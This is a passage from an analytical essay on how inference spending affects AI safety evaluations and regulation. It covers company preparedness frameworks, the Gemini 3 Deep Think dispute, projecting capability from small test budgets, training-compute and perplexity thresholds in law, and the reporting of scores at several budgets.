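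Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy specified using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold. Anthropic replaced these numbers with a more general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods go out of date and the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer. In the version history it keeps online, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that month that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, which means generating several answers and keeping the best one. Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

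The current policy, completely rewritten in February 2026, is looser still. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. This flexibility is reasonable, since any dollar limit from 2024 would be badly out of date by now. But unless the report includes the test budgets, an outsider can't tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the test stopped too soon.

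The same problem affects system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models to describe their tests. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that these models have the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released, and that Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in the card. A ranking like this is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it can't show how close either model would come to a threshold if an attacker spent a hundred times as much.

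### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

In February 2026 this gap in the frameworks led to a public argument. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use much more computing on each question. According to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the first version cost 100 times as much as ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary model, a gain of 7 points for each tenfold increase in spending.

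The February upgrade scored 84.6%. It also scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering*. Google offered it to subscribers on its most expensive plan and to selected researchers and companies, but published no safety results with it. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a blog post about the dispute, quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who thought it "seems nuts" to skip a report after such a large jump. He added that the incentives are bad if companies that disclose risks get scrutiny while those that disclose nothing avoid it.

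After correcting its first statement, Google said that the upgrade didn't technically require a new assessment under its framework, but that the company had run extra safety tests anyway and would soon share the results. The blog post called both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the critics had missed the real problem, which was that AI companies and safety organisations hadn't adapted to a world in which intelligence depends on inference compute. Most frameworks dated from around 2023, before extra inference compute made much difference. He argued that anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more compute than Deep Think could already get far greater abilities. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro with a very good scaffold and, say, $1,000 of inference, he thought, releasing Deep Think would probably have changed little for safety, except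 by making a good scaffold easier for casual users to get.

The blog post argued that Google owed the public a test either way. If outsiders could already build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro in one before releasing it. If they couldn't, Deep Think was a new capability and needed its own test. The post also argued that much of the difficulty of using a large budget is working out how to use it well. Someone who can pay $1,000 for an answer is much better off than someone who must first spend months designing the system that produces it. The evidence on scaffolds supports this, since the same model's results can vary widely with the software around it.

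Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google released on its own shortly afterwards. Both sides had assumed that Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with more compute. Without Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the puzzles, so about 46 points of the 53.5-point jump over Gemini 3 Pro came with the new model, and Deep Think added 7.5. This undermines Brown's defence of the release, because nobody outside Google could have put Gemini 3.1 Pro into a scaffold of their own when Deep Think came out. His general point about the frameworks doesn't depend on this case.

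Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported the model's safety results later that month. Google ran most of the tests in Deep Think mode and found that the model had reached no critical capability level. On cyberattacks, where earlier models had already passed the alert threshold, Google tested it both with and without Deep Think. After accounting for inference costs, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think. Even at high levels of inference, it showed no greater ability with Deep Think than without.

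The extra computing that helped with puzzles apparently didn't improve the most worrying skill. That supports Google's judgement that the mode itself was not a new danger, though the public couldn't know this on the day of release. The card also doesn't define "high levels" in tokens or dollars, so its results are hard to compare with AISI's finding that newer models keep improving at cyber tasks up to tens of millions of tokens.

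Google's current framework, published two months later, still leaves room for the same dispute. It requires a full assessment of a new model version only if the version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if this could undermine the earlier case that the model's risks were acceptable. Google normally checks for such changes after further training. A product can run an unchanged model for longer, or in a better scaffold, without further training, so that check might never happen.

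### Testing at small budgets and projecting upward

In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) calls current safety evaluations "broken" because they typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference. AISI's figures are consistent with his estimate of the usual cost, since even its long cyber runs averaged about $10.

Companies can't close this gap just by raising their caps. A modest suite of 50 tasks with five runs each costs up to $25,000 at $100 per run, but would cost $2.5 billion at $10 million per run. Long runs also take time, however much a company spends. Brown points out that if models work for months, the only sure way to find out what one can do after a month is to run it for a month.

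He therefore wants safety evaluations to project the effect of more computing from what evaluators can afford to measure. AISI has suggested much the same, extrapolating from the early part of a capability curve to estimate what longer runs would achieve. In the simplest version, the evaluator assumes that the curve keeps rising in a straight line on a logarithmic axis and works out what score on a cheap test would mean trouble at the attacker's budget:

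alarm level = threshold − slope × log₁₀(attacker's budget / test budget)

For the invented company, with a threshold of 50%, a slope of 15 and an attacker who can spend $10,000, the alarm level on a $100 test is 50 − 15 × 2, or 20%. The model scored exactly that, so the company should have investigated instead of clearing it. If the attacker can spend $10 million, the formula gives −25%. No score can be that low, so a $100 test can't clear any model with that slope. If the curve has nearly flattened, with a slope of only 1, the alarm level for the same attacker is 45%, and a $100 test can clear models that score below that.

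The slope is an estimate. With 250 independent runs capped at $100, the company could measure a gain of 15 points between $10 and $100, but the true gain could easily be anywhere from about 10 to 20. At 20 points per tenfold increase in budget, the model would reach the threshold at about $3,200. At 10 points, it would not reach it until $100,000. Any projection needs a range like this, and the range widens as the projection extends further beyond the data.

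A straight-line projection can also be wrong in either direction. An evaluator who had stopped every run of AISI's simulated network attack at 10 million tokens would have seen no completed attacks and projected none at 100 million, although one model completed the attack within 100 million. Counting completed steps would have given some warning, but many dangerous tasks have no natural milestones to count. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that agents' gains slowed at very large budgets, where a straight line would overstate the danger.

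Larger budgets may also pay for a different kind of system. The run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used thousands of agents that exchanged results, and tests of a single agent on a $100 budget may not predict what such a team can do. By the time Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer in 2024, it had also found that it couldn't confidently predict the effects of the next stage of scaling with its techniques. That buffer was mainly about larger training runs, but predicting the effect of larger inference budgets involves the same kind of guess.

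A company can check a projection with a few expensive runs instead of paying for a full test. The invented company could run 20 tasks once each, with a cap of $10,000 per run, for at most $200,000. About ten successes would support the projected 50%, while about four would suggest that the curve had flattened near 20%. Twenty runs are too few to measure the success rate precisely, but they can reveal a badly wrong projection before release.

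Brown also sees expensive tests as a way to find a dangerous ability before many people can afford to use it, which gives the company time to prepare. In his example, something that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, a 10,000-fold fall. If prices fell at Epoch AI's average rate instead, the $1 million result would still cost about $77,000 after a year and would take about three and a half years to reach $100. The threat would then be less immediate, but the early test would be more valuable because the company would have more time to act on the result.

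### The typical user's budget

Testing costs the least when a company uses a typical user's budget, with the default settings and whatever allowance the product includes. This makes sense for harms from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence, where the number of people affected matters more than what any one user could achieve with unlimited tokens. It also gives a reasonable estimate of what an impulsive person with a subscription could do.

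Testing at the typical customer's budget is a poor rule for misuse, because the people who cause the most harm aren't typical. A company that tests at $100 because most customers spend less than that has tested for the wrong group. The result also goes out of date as prices fall, because the same amount of money buys more computation.

### The attacker's budget

Companies can instead set the budget by what the most capable attacker they consider plausible could spend. This fits Anthropic's and Google's existing thresholds, which describe attackers in enough detail to imply roughly what each could spend. Brown proposes a version of this rule in the abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, where he calls for preparedness frameworks that account for "realistic high-compute use".

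Much depends on which budget the company considers realistic. If it plans for a state that can spend $10 million per task, almost any strong model might cross the threshold, and the safeguards would then restrict many legitimate users. A state with that much money can also hire experts, so the model may add less to its abilities than to those of a small group with $50,000. Companies therefore have good reason to compare the cost of an attack with and without AI, as Google does for cyberattacks, rather than check only whether the model eventually succeeds.

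Large budgets are also easier to notice. An attacker who spends $10 million through a company's own service leaves a trail of payments and requests, although the attacker may spread them over many accounts. The company has no such trail if the attacker steals the weights. Brown argues that weights become relatively less important as inference matters more, because a thief also needs the chips to run the model at scale. He still thinks securing the weights matters enormously.

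A larger inference budget may add little danger when the main obstacle is physical work. Suppose an attack requires a good plan and skilled laboratory work, and the attackers have a 4% chance of getting the laboratory work right. If a larger budget raises the chance of a good plan from 20% to 50%, the attack's chance of success rises from 0.8% to 2%. For a cyberattack that needs no laboratory work, the same improvement would raise the chance of success from 20% to 50%. No budget could raise the laboratory attack's chance of success above 4% unless the model also made the attackers better at laboratory work.

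Google's results fit this objection. In Deep Think mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate and actionable information about weapons, but its instructions for critical stages were not complete enough. The objection has less force against Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which assumes a team that already has trained scientists and mainly lacks a world-leading specialist to help with design. Much of that specialist's work is thinking, so a larger budget could matter a lot. An increase from 0.8% to 2% also matters if the result could be a pandemic.

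### Testing up to the plateau

The remaining rule is to keep raising the budget until performance stops improving, which spares the company from guessing how much an attacker could spend. AISI favours a similar approach. It writes that policymakers and developers need accurate estimates of the best a model can do, rather than results at one fixed budget.

But some models show no plateau at any budget that evaluators have tried, and an apparent one may reflect a weak scaffold. Model E's lack of progress on Cybench would look like a plateau even if a better memory system could have helped it make progress again. Reaching the plateau may also cost far more than any attacker would pay. AISI recommends a smaller budget, the one at which the cost per success is lowest. That budget is relevant to an attacker who can repeat the attack on many targets, but testing only up to it can understate the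 danger from one who needs to succeed only once and will pay whatever it takes.

For deliberate misuse, the attacker's budget is the best starting point, because a threshold is supposed to describe what particular people could do with a model. A plateau in the score is more useful as a reason to stop early. If the score levels off at $500 in a strong scaffold and the assumed attacker has $100,000, the company can reasonably do a few longer runs to check for a late jump, then stop and save most of the money. If the score is still climbing when the test budget runs out, a result below the threshold isn't enough to clear the model. The company then has to test further, publish a projection with its range of error, or add the safeguards as if the model had already crossed the threshold.

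## Limits based on training when ability also comes from later spending

Company frameworks rely on tests of what a model can do, but most AI laws start from how much computing the developer used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois as having enacted such a law.

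None of the three thresholds counts the computing that customers use after release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the EU threshold as not addressing inference. This is almost right, but the Act's recitals count computing used to improve a model before deployment, including computing used to generate synthetic training data, which requires running inference. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

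### Why laws count training operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, with a standard rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over. A developer can therefore tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and the AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that one will. Applying the threshold doesn't require agreement on a test of dangerous ability, and a weak scaffold doesn't lower the operation count.

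For several years, training compute was also a decent guide to ability. The best models came from a few enormous training runs at a few companies. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, says the thresholds are meant to identify the few potentially dangerous systems without having to regulate all the others.

The EU threshold is more flexible than its critics sometimes acknowledge, because the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria include benchmark results and numbers of users. But someone has to notice the model first, and the main advantage of a compute threshold is that it removes the need to search for models.

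### Ord's argument

Ord begins with research on how the two kinds of compute substitute for each other. At the margins that researchers had studied, ten times more inference often improved performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. He turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in factors of ten (orders of magnitude):

effective training = factors of ten in pretraining + 0.7 × extra factors of ten in inference

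A model trained with 10^24 operations is below every legal threshold. If a user multiplies its inference by 10,000 (four factors of ten), the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model then performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations, which is above every threshold, although its training hasn't changed.

Training a bigger model raises the cost of everything it does, but a user can devote extra inference entirely to the one problem that matters. Ord therefore thinks the first threat might come from a very large increase in inference, such as 100,000-fold, on a small number of important tasks.

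*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends roughly that lawmakers add inference to the training compute total, arguing that any measure of performance should include it. Ord objects that current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on what people did with them. The same model weights could go from legal to over the limit because a customer spent more on inference.

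He also says the main limitation of his argument is that many techniques for using extra inference plateau, and getting past the plateau takes researchers a lot of work. Somebody who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the inference might therefore waste most of it. In early 2025 he expected this protection to weaken quickly, because OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

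### The exchange rate

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument in August 2026 during a fellowship at MIRI, though his analysis doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. He estimated that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much inference compute. Ord's rule implies almost the same rate, since 1 / 0.7 is about 1.4. He and Ord disagree mainly about how far anyone can keep trading at that rate.

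The figure of 25 is rough. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained with ten times as many operations reached with 111,300, a factor of 14. Both factors count tokens, and a smaller model usually needs less computation per token. If its tokens cost a third as much, using 25 times as many costs about 8 times as much.

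Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a developer can save $50 million by training a smaller model that needs 25 times as much inference.

- **One task.** An agent run that costs $100 on the larger model costs $2,500 on the smaller one. Someone who wants one result pays $2,400 more and avoids a $50 million training run.
- **A service with ten million users.** If each user makes ten requests a day, and a request costs 25 cents instead of 1 cent, the extra inference costs $24 million a day. The saving is gone in about two days, or in a week if the smaller model's tokens cost a third as much.

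A company with a mass market therefore has a strong reason to train the bigger model and cross the threshold openly. But someone with a few very valuable tasks, such as a serious cyberattack, can get around the threshold by spending more on inference. The expense does limit the scale of the damage because, as Ord points out, if a capability takes 100 times the inference, the same chips can apply it to only 1% as many tasks at once.

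As the training gap widens, the inference needed to close it grows faster than the gap itself. Matching a model with 100 times the training takes about 630 times the inference, and matching one with 1,000 times the training, as in Ord's example, takes about 16,000 times. An answer that takes the larger model 100,000 tokens would take the smaller one 1.6 billion. Budgets of that size exist, but they help only if the model keeps making progress as it uses more tokens.

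Ruiloba Portilla found that scores eventually flattened in every period he examined, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Two open-weight OpenAI models, which anyone can download and run, illustrate this well because they came out on the same day. The larger one had nine times the training compute and did better at every effort setting. It also gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Top performance still takes both kinds of compute. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should take into account what extra inference can add. He also concludes that his results slightly weaken Ord's worry about a jump from 10^24 to 10^27.

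The plateaus may not hold for long agent runs, though. Much of the analysis uses question sets, and the newer models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were often still improving on agent tasks when they reached the cap.

### Capable models below the line

*The Inference Gap*, which Caparelli Piochi presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes the stronger claim that models below the EU threshold can already match frontier ability through extended inference. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, around a third of the threshold, and matched the performance OpenAI reported for o1.

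R1 is good evidence that a capable model can stay below a training-compute limit, but poor evidence that compute at run time brought it level with o1. Both models reasoned at length before answering, so R1 didn't catch up simply by using more compute at run time than o1. OpenAI also kept o1's training compute secret, so outsiders can't say how large the gap in training compute was. Better and more efficient training may explain most of how R1 caught up.

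Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that better training can have this effect at the frontier too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company's cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a 10^26 threshold on its own left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation.

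*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, cautions that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, a threshold that many people thought marked the frontier misses a good part of it, even before counting any extra tokens customers use.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 threshold would raise costs for smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Limiting the rule to large developers would answer much of that objection. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors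 because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

If training compute no longer tracks ability, regulators could measure what the training achieved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to do this on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

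loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

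Under the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

A loss of 0.70 may not be far off. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

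A loss limit would have an advantage over a compute limit, because a company couldn't get around it with more efficient pretraining. But loss measures only the first stage of building a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and the move to reasoning models, which a loss limit would have missed.

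Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point with numbers on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The table gives the examples from his reply, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

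| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The same problem arises with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

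Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would react. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a company could easily worsen its measured loss without making the model weaker. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research.

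Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's capability index to their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace remained, with a 95% range from 35% to 75%.

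Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. The actual slowdown could easily be smaller, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would move staff and chips to work the cap didn't cover. Halving the speed might still be worthwhile. Toby Ord had worried that OpenAI's chart was misleading because recent models train more on code, but Ivanov got much the same result with web text.

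### What reinforcement learning adds and what spending adds

The jump from GPT-4o to o1 combines two changes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and o1 used many more tokens on each question. Kaplan's figures don't separate the two changes, and Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points a year also mixes better training with longer reasoning. The difference matters a lot for regulation, because a developer pays for reinforcement learning once, before release, while users pay for inference every time they use the model.

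Evaluators can separate the two by running both models at both budgets. Here is an invented example.

| | 1,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 33% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 58% |

The total gain is 28 points. Reinforcement learning adds 8 points at the small budget, and the extra tokens add 3 without reinforcement learning. The other 17 points appear only when the model has both, so they can't be credited to the developer or the user alone. Reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching the model to use a budget it would otherwise waste.

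*How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the gains from reinforcement learning and inference on OpenAI's original charts for o1. On logarithmic axes, accuracy rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with inference. A gain that takes 10 times more inference would therefore take about 100 times more reinforcement learning. This comparison covers one model from 2024, and the charts had no numbers on their computing axes. It still helps explain why companies pay for both, because even a 100-fold increase in a one-off cost can be cheaper than a tenfold increase on every request.

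Training-compute laws count reinforcement learning, which has become a larger part of the total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* found that this kind of training had grown much faster than pretraining. A perplexity limit leaves out reinforcement learning. Neither kind of limit counts what a customer spends at run time, and a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's measured perplexity.

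### Other legal triggers

A law could apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, however the developer produced that ability. The three main bills before the US Congress take a similar approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of 4 December.

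Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. A limit on inputs could cover training compute, as well as the inference that a company's own AI researchers use.

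A test result means little without the inference budget behind it, so limits based on tested ability have the same weakness that company frameworks already have. Testing also has to wait until a model exists, while a compute threshold can apply when the developer is still planning it.

Lawmakers can also base duties on the developer's size. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act had tiers by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small firms. But revenue is a poor guide to a model's ability, since a small laboratory can release a strong model. The run-time spending may also come from someone other than the developer, such as a wealthy customer or a government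 that has downloaded the weights.

A trigger on large-scale inference, the most direct response, would mostly measure a model's popularity. Running a model takes about 2 operations per token for each parameter active at the time. If 900 million people each used 10,000 tokens a week on a model with 100 billion active parameters, everyday requests such as recipes and homework would pass a limit of 10^25 operations in under six weeks. The most impressive run yet, in which OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, would fall well below that limit. Those tokens come to about 2.6 × 10^22 operations with 100 billion active parameters, or 2.6 × 10^23 with a trillion.

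A trigger would therefore have to apply to single projects or customers, so somebody would have to monitor what customers do. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already have a commercial technical basis. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Customers can also split a project across several accounts, and closely monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than keeping records of training runs.

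Caparelli Piochi suggests that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call. That figure would be easy to verify, but it wouldn't limit total reasoning, because a scaffold can make as many calls as its owner will pay for.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing, including inference, and shrink the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The proposal would slow the arrival of better models, but it would not stop a customer from spending more on an existing one, and it might leave more chips available for that.

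For now, training compute works best as a first filter for deciding which developers have to test their models, a view Ansari shares. Lawmakers can then account for later spending by lowering the threshold. At the estimated exchange rate, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 accounts for users who spend about 25 times more at run time, and lowering it to 10^24 accounts for about 630 times more. In 2025, Ord suggested a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models that had the extra training needed to benefit from long reasoning. That training has since become standard, so his special case would now cover most new models above the lower threshold.

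## Whether evaluations should report results at several spending levels

Company frameworks and laws based on tested ability both need test results that state the inference budget, but most published evaluations still give one score per model. Several researchers want evaluators to report more. Evaluators could at least state the budget behind each score. They could also publish results at a few fixed budgets, such as $1, $10 and $100 per task, or the full curve of capability against budget.

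Few readers would mistake a score of "57% at $100 per task" for what a free chatbot achieves. With a second score at $10, they can also see how much the extra $90 improved the result. A full curve of scores against spending shows at which levels the gains came and whether the score was still rising at the highest level tested.

### The main proposals

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance at a range of budgets and, where possible, explaining the gains. Suppose a larger budget raises a model's score on 100 tasks from 40% to 50%. The model may have solved ten tasks that it never solved before, or it may now always solve twenty tasks that it used to solve half the time. The score rises by the same amount in both cases, but a buyer who needs dependable results would want to know which one happened.

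They also want evaluators to document how many answers a model may submit, what feedback it gets, and whether the budget goes to one long trajectory or several short ones. Evaluators should explain how these choices fit the user or attacker they have in mind. To track progress, they should compare models at the same budgets, across a wide range.

Brown's slides for Stanford CS224R (2026) show why it matters to compare models at equal budgets. GPT-5.5 looked little better than GPT-5.4 until he matched their budgets. *The Cost Of Intelligence Isn’t Going Up, Your Expectations Are*, a personal blog post on longform.social, describes a chart of the two models at five effort levels, where GPT-5.5 scored higher with fewer tokens. A table of top scores can easily hide such a gain. Suppose an old model scores 72% with 20,000 tokens and 80% with 40,000, while a new one scores 82% with 20,000. Their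 best scores differ by 2 points, but at 20,000 tokens the new model scores 10 points higher.

In the abstract of his conference talk, Brown argues that single-number benchmarks "obscure both capability and safety-relevant trends" and proposes evaluating models with curves of performance against compute.

AISI is developing a rule for how large a test's budget must be. Its "minimum informative budget" depends on whether a model's reach, the range of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing with more compute. Suppose a model solves 38 of 100 tasks with a $1 cap, 55 with $10, 65 with $100 and still 65 with $1,000. A $10 cap would be too low, and a $100 cap would be enough. AISI already tests frontier models at several budgets and reports reach and reliability at each one, so that readers can tell whether a model did poorly because it is weak or because the budget was too small.

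This rule is hard to combine with matched budgets, because each model has its own minimum. If an older model stops gaining at $10 and a newer one at $1,000, testing each at its own minimum makes the budgets unequal again. Evaluators can avoid this by testing both models up to the larger amount. If a model's reach is still growing at the largest budget they can afford, they can only report that the test was too small.

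### Tokens, dollars or hours

Evaluators also have to choose what to put on the horizontal axis, and the choice can change which model looks better.

Token counts are the closest measure of the work a model does, and they don't change when a company changes its prices. But a large model uses more computing per token than a small one, and totals depend on which tokens the evaluator counts. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model received 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens in a run on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. A chart of output tokens alone would leave out 99% of the total.

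Costs in dollars depend heavily on how much of the input the model has already processed. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with a 98% discount on input it has already processed. At those prices, the output cost $11,000. The input would have cost about $226,000 with no discount and about $4,500 if the discount applied to all of it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm uses the typical share of discounted text in live measurements, instead of the share that occurred during its test.

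Prices also change for reasons unrelated to ability. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives Fable 5.1's old prices as $10 and $50. Even if Fable 5.2 had needed the same number of tokens for the same results, each result would have become 20% cheaper.

A task can cost more even when tokens get cheaper. Fame Systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users* reports that Anthropic cut the price of repeated text by three-quarters with Fable 5.1. At maximum effort, however, the model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, and the average task on the index cost $3.76, 20% more than before.

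Elapsed time matters to a customer who is waiting, and to a defender who has to notice an attack before it succeeds. But paying more can make a system faster without making it more capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price. A run that takes 100 minutes and costs $100 could take as little as 40 minutes and cost $200, with no improvement in the result. Adding agents makes elapsed time an even less reliable measure of ability. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours with about 10,000 agents working at once.

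It is safest to record input, repeated input and output tokens separately, along with the elapsed time and the cost under a dated price list. Anyone can then recalculate the cost when prices change, which is hard to do from a dollar figure alone.

### Comparing an agent with a person

Most people can't tell whether a result is impressive, even from a well-labelled curve. METR's July 2026 note on metrics describes ways to summarise a curve, some of which compare the agent with a human. In the note, s_A(x) is the score an agent reaches after spending x, and s_H(x) is the score a human reaches for the same amount.

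| Metric | What it measures | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | Performance for, say, $100 | The score is still rising |
| Score at the plateau | The best practical performance | The curve never flattens |
| Cost of a fixed score | Spending needed to reach, say, 50% | The agent never reaches it |
| Return on spending | The gain from a larger budget | The gains follow no regular pattern |
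| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent matches a human | The agent wins at every budget |
| Saving against a human | The most money the agent can save | The human cost is hard to estimate |

METR considers a single score good enough if performance levels off at a low budget. Reporting results at several spending levels matters most when extra spending still brings large gains.

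The expenditure horizon is the largest budget x at which agents do at least as well as people given the same budget, or s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x). It suits tasks where agents improve quickly at first and then slow down, while people keep making progress and eventually overtake them. METR (2026) tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

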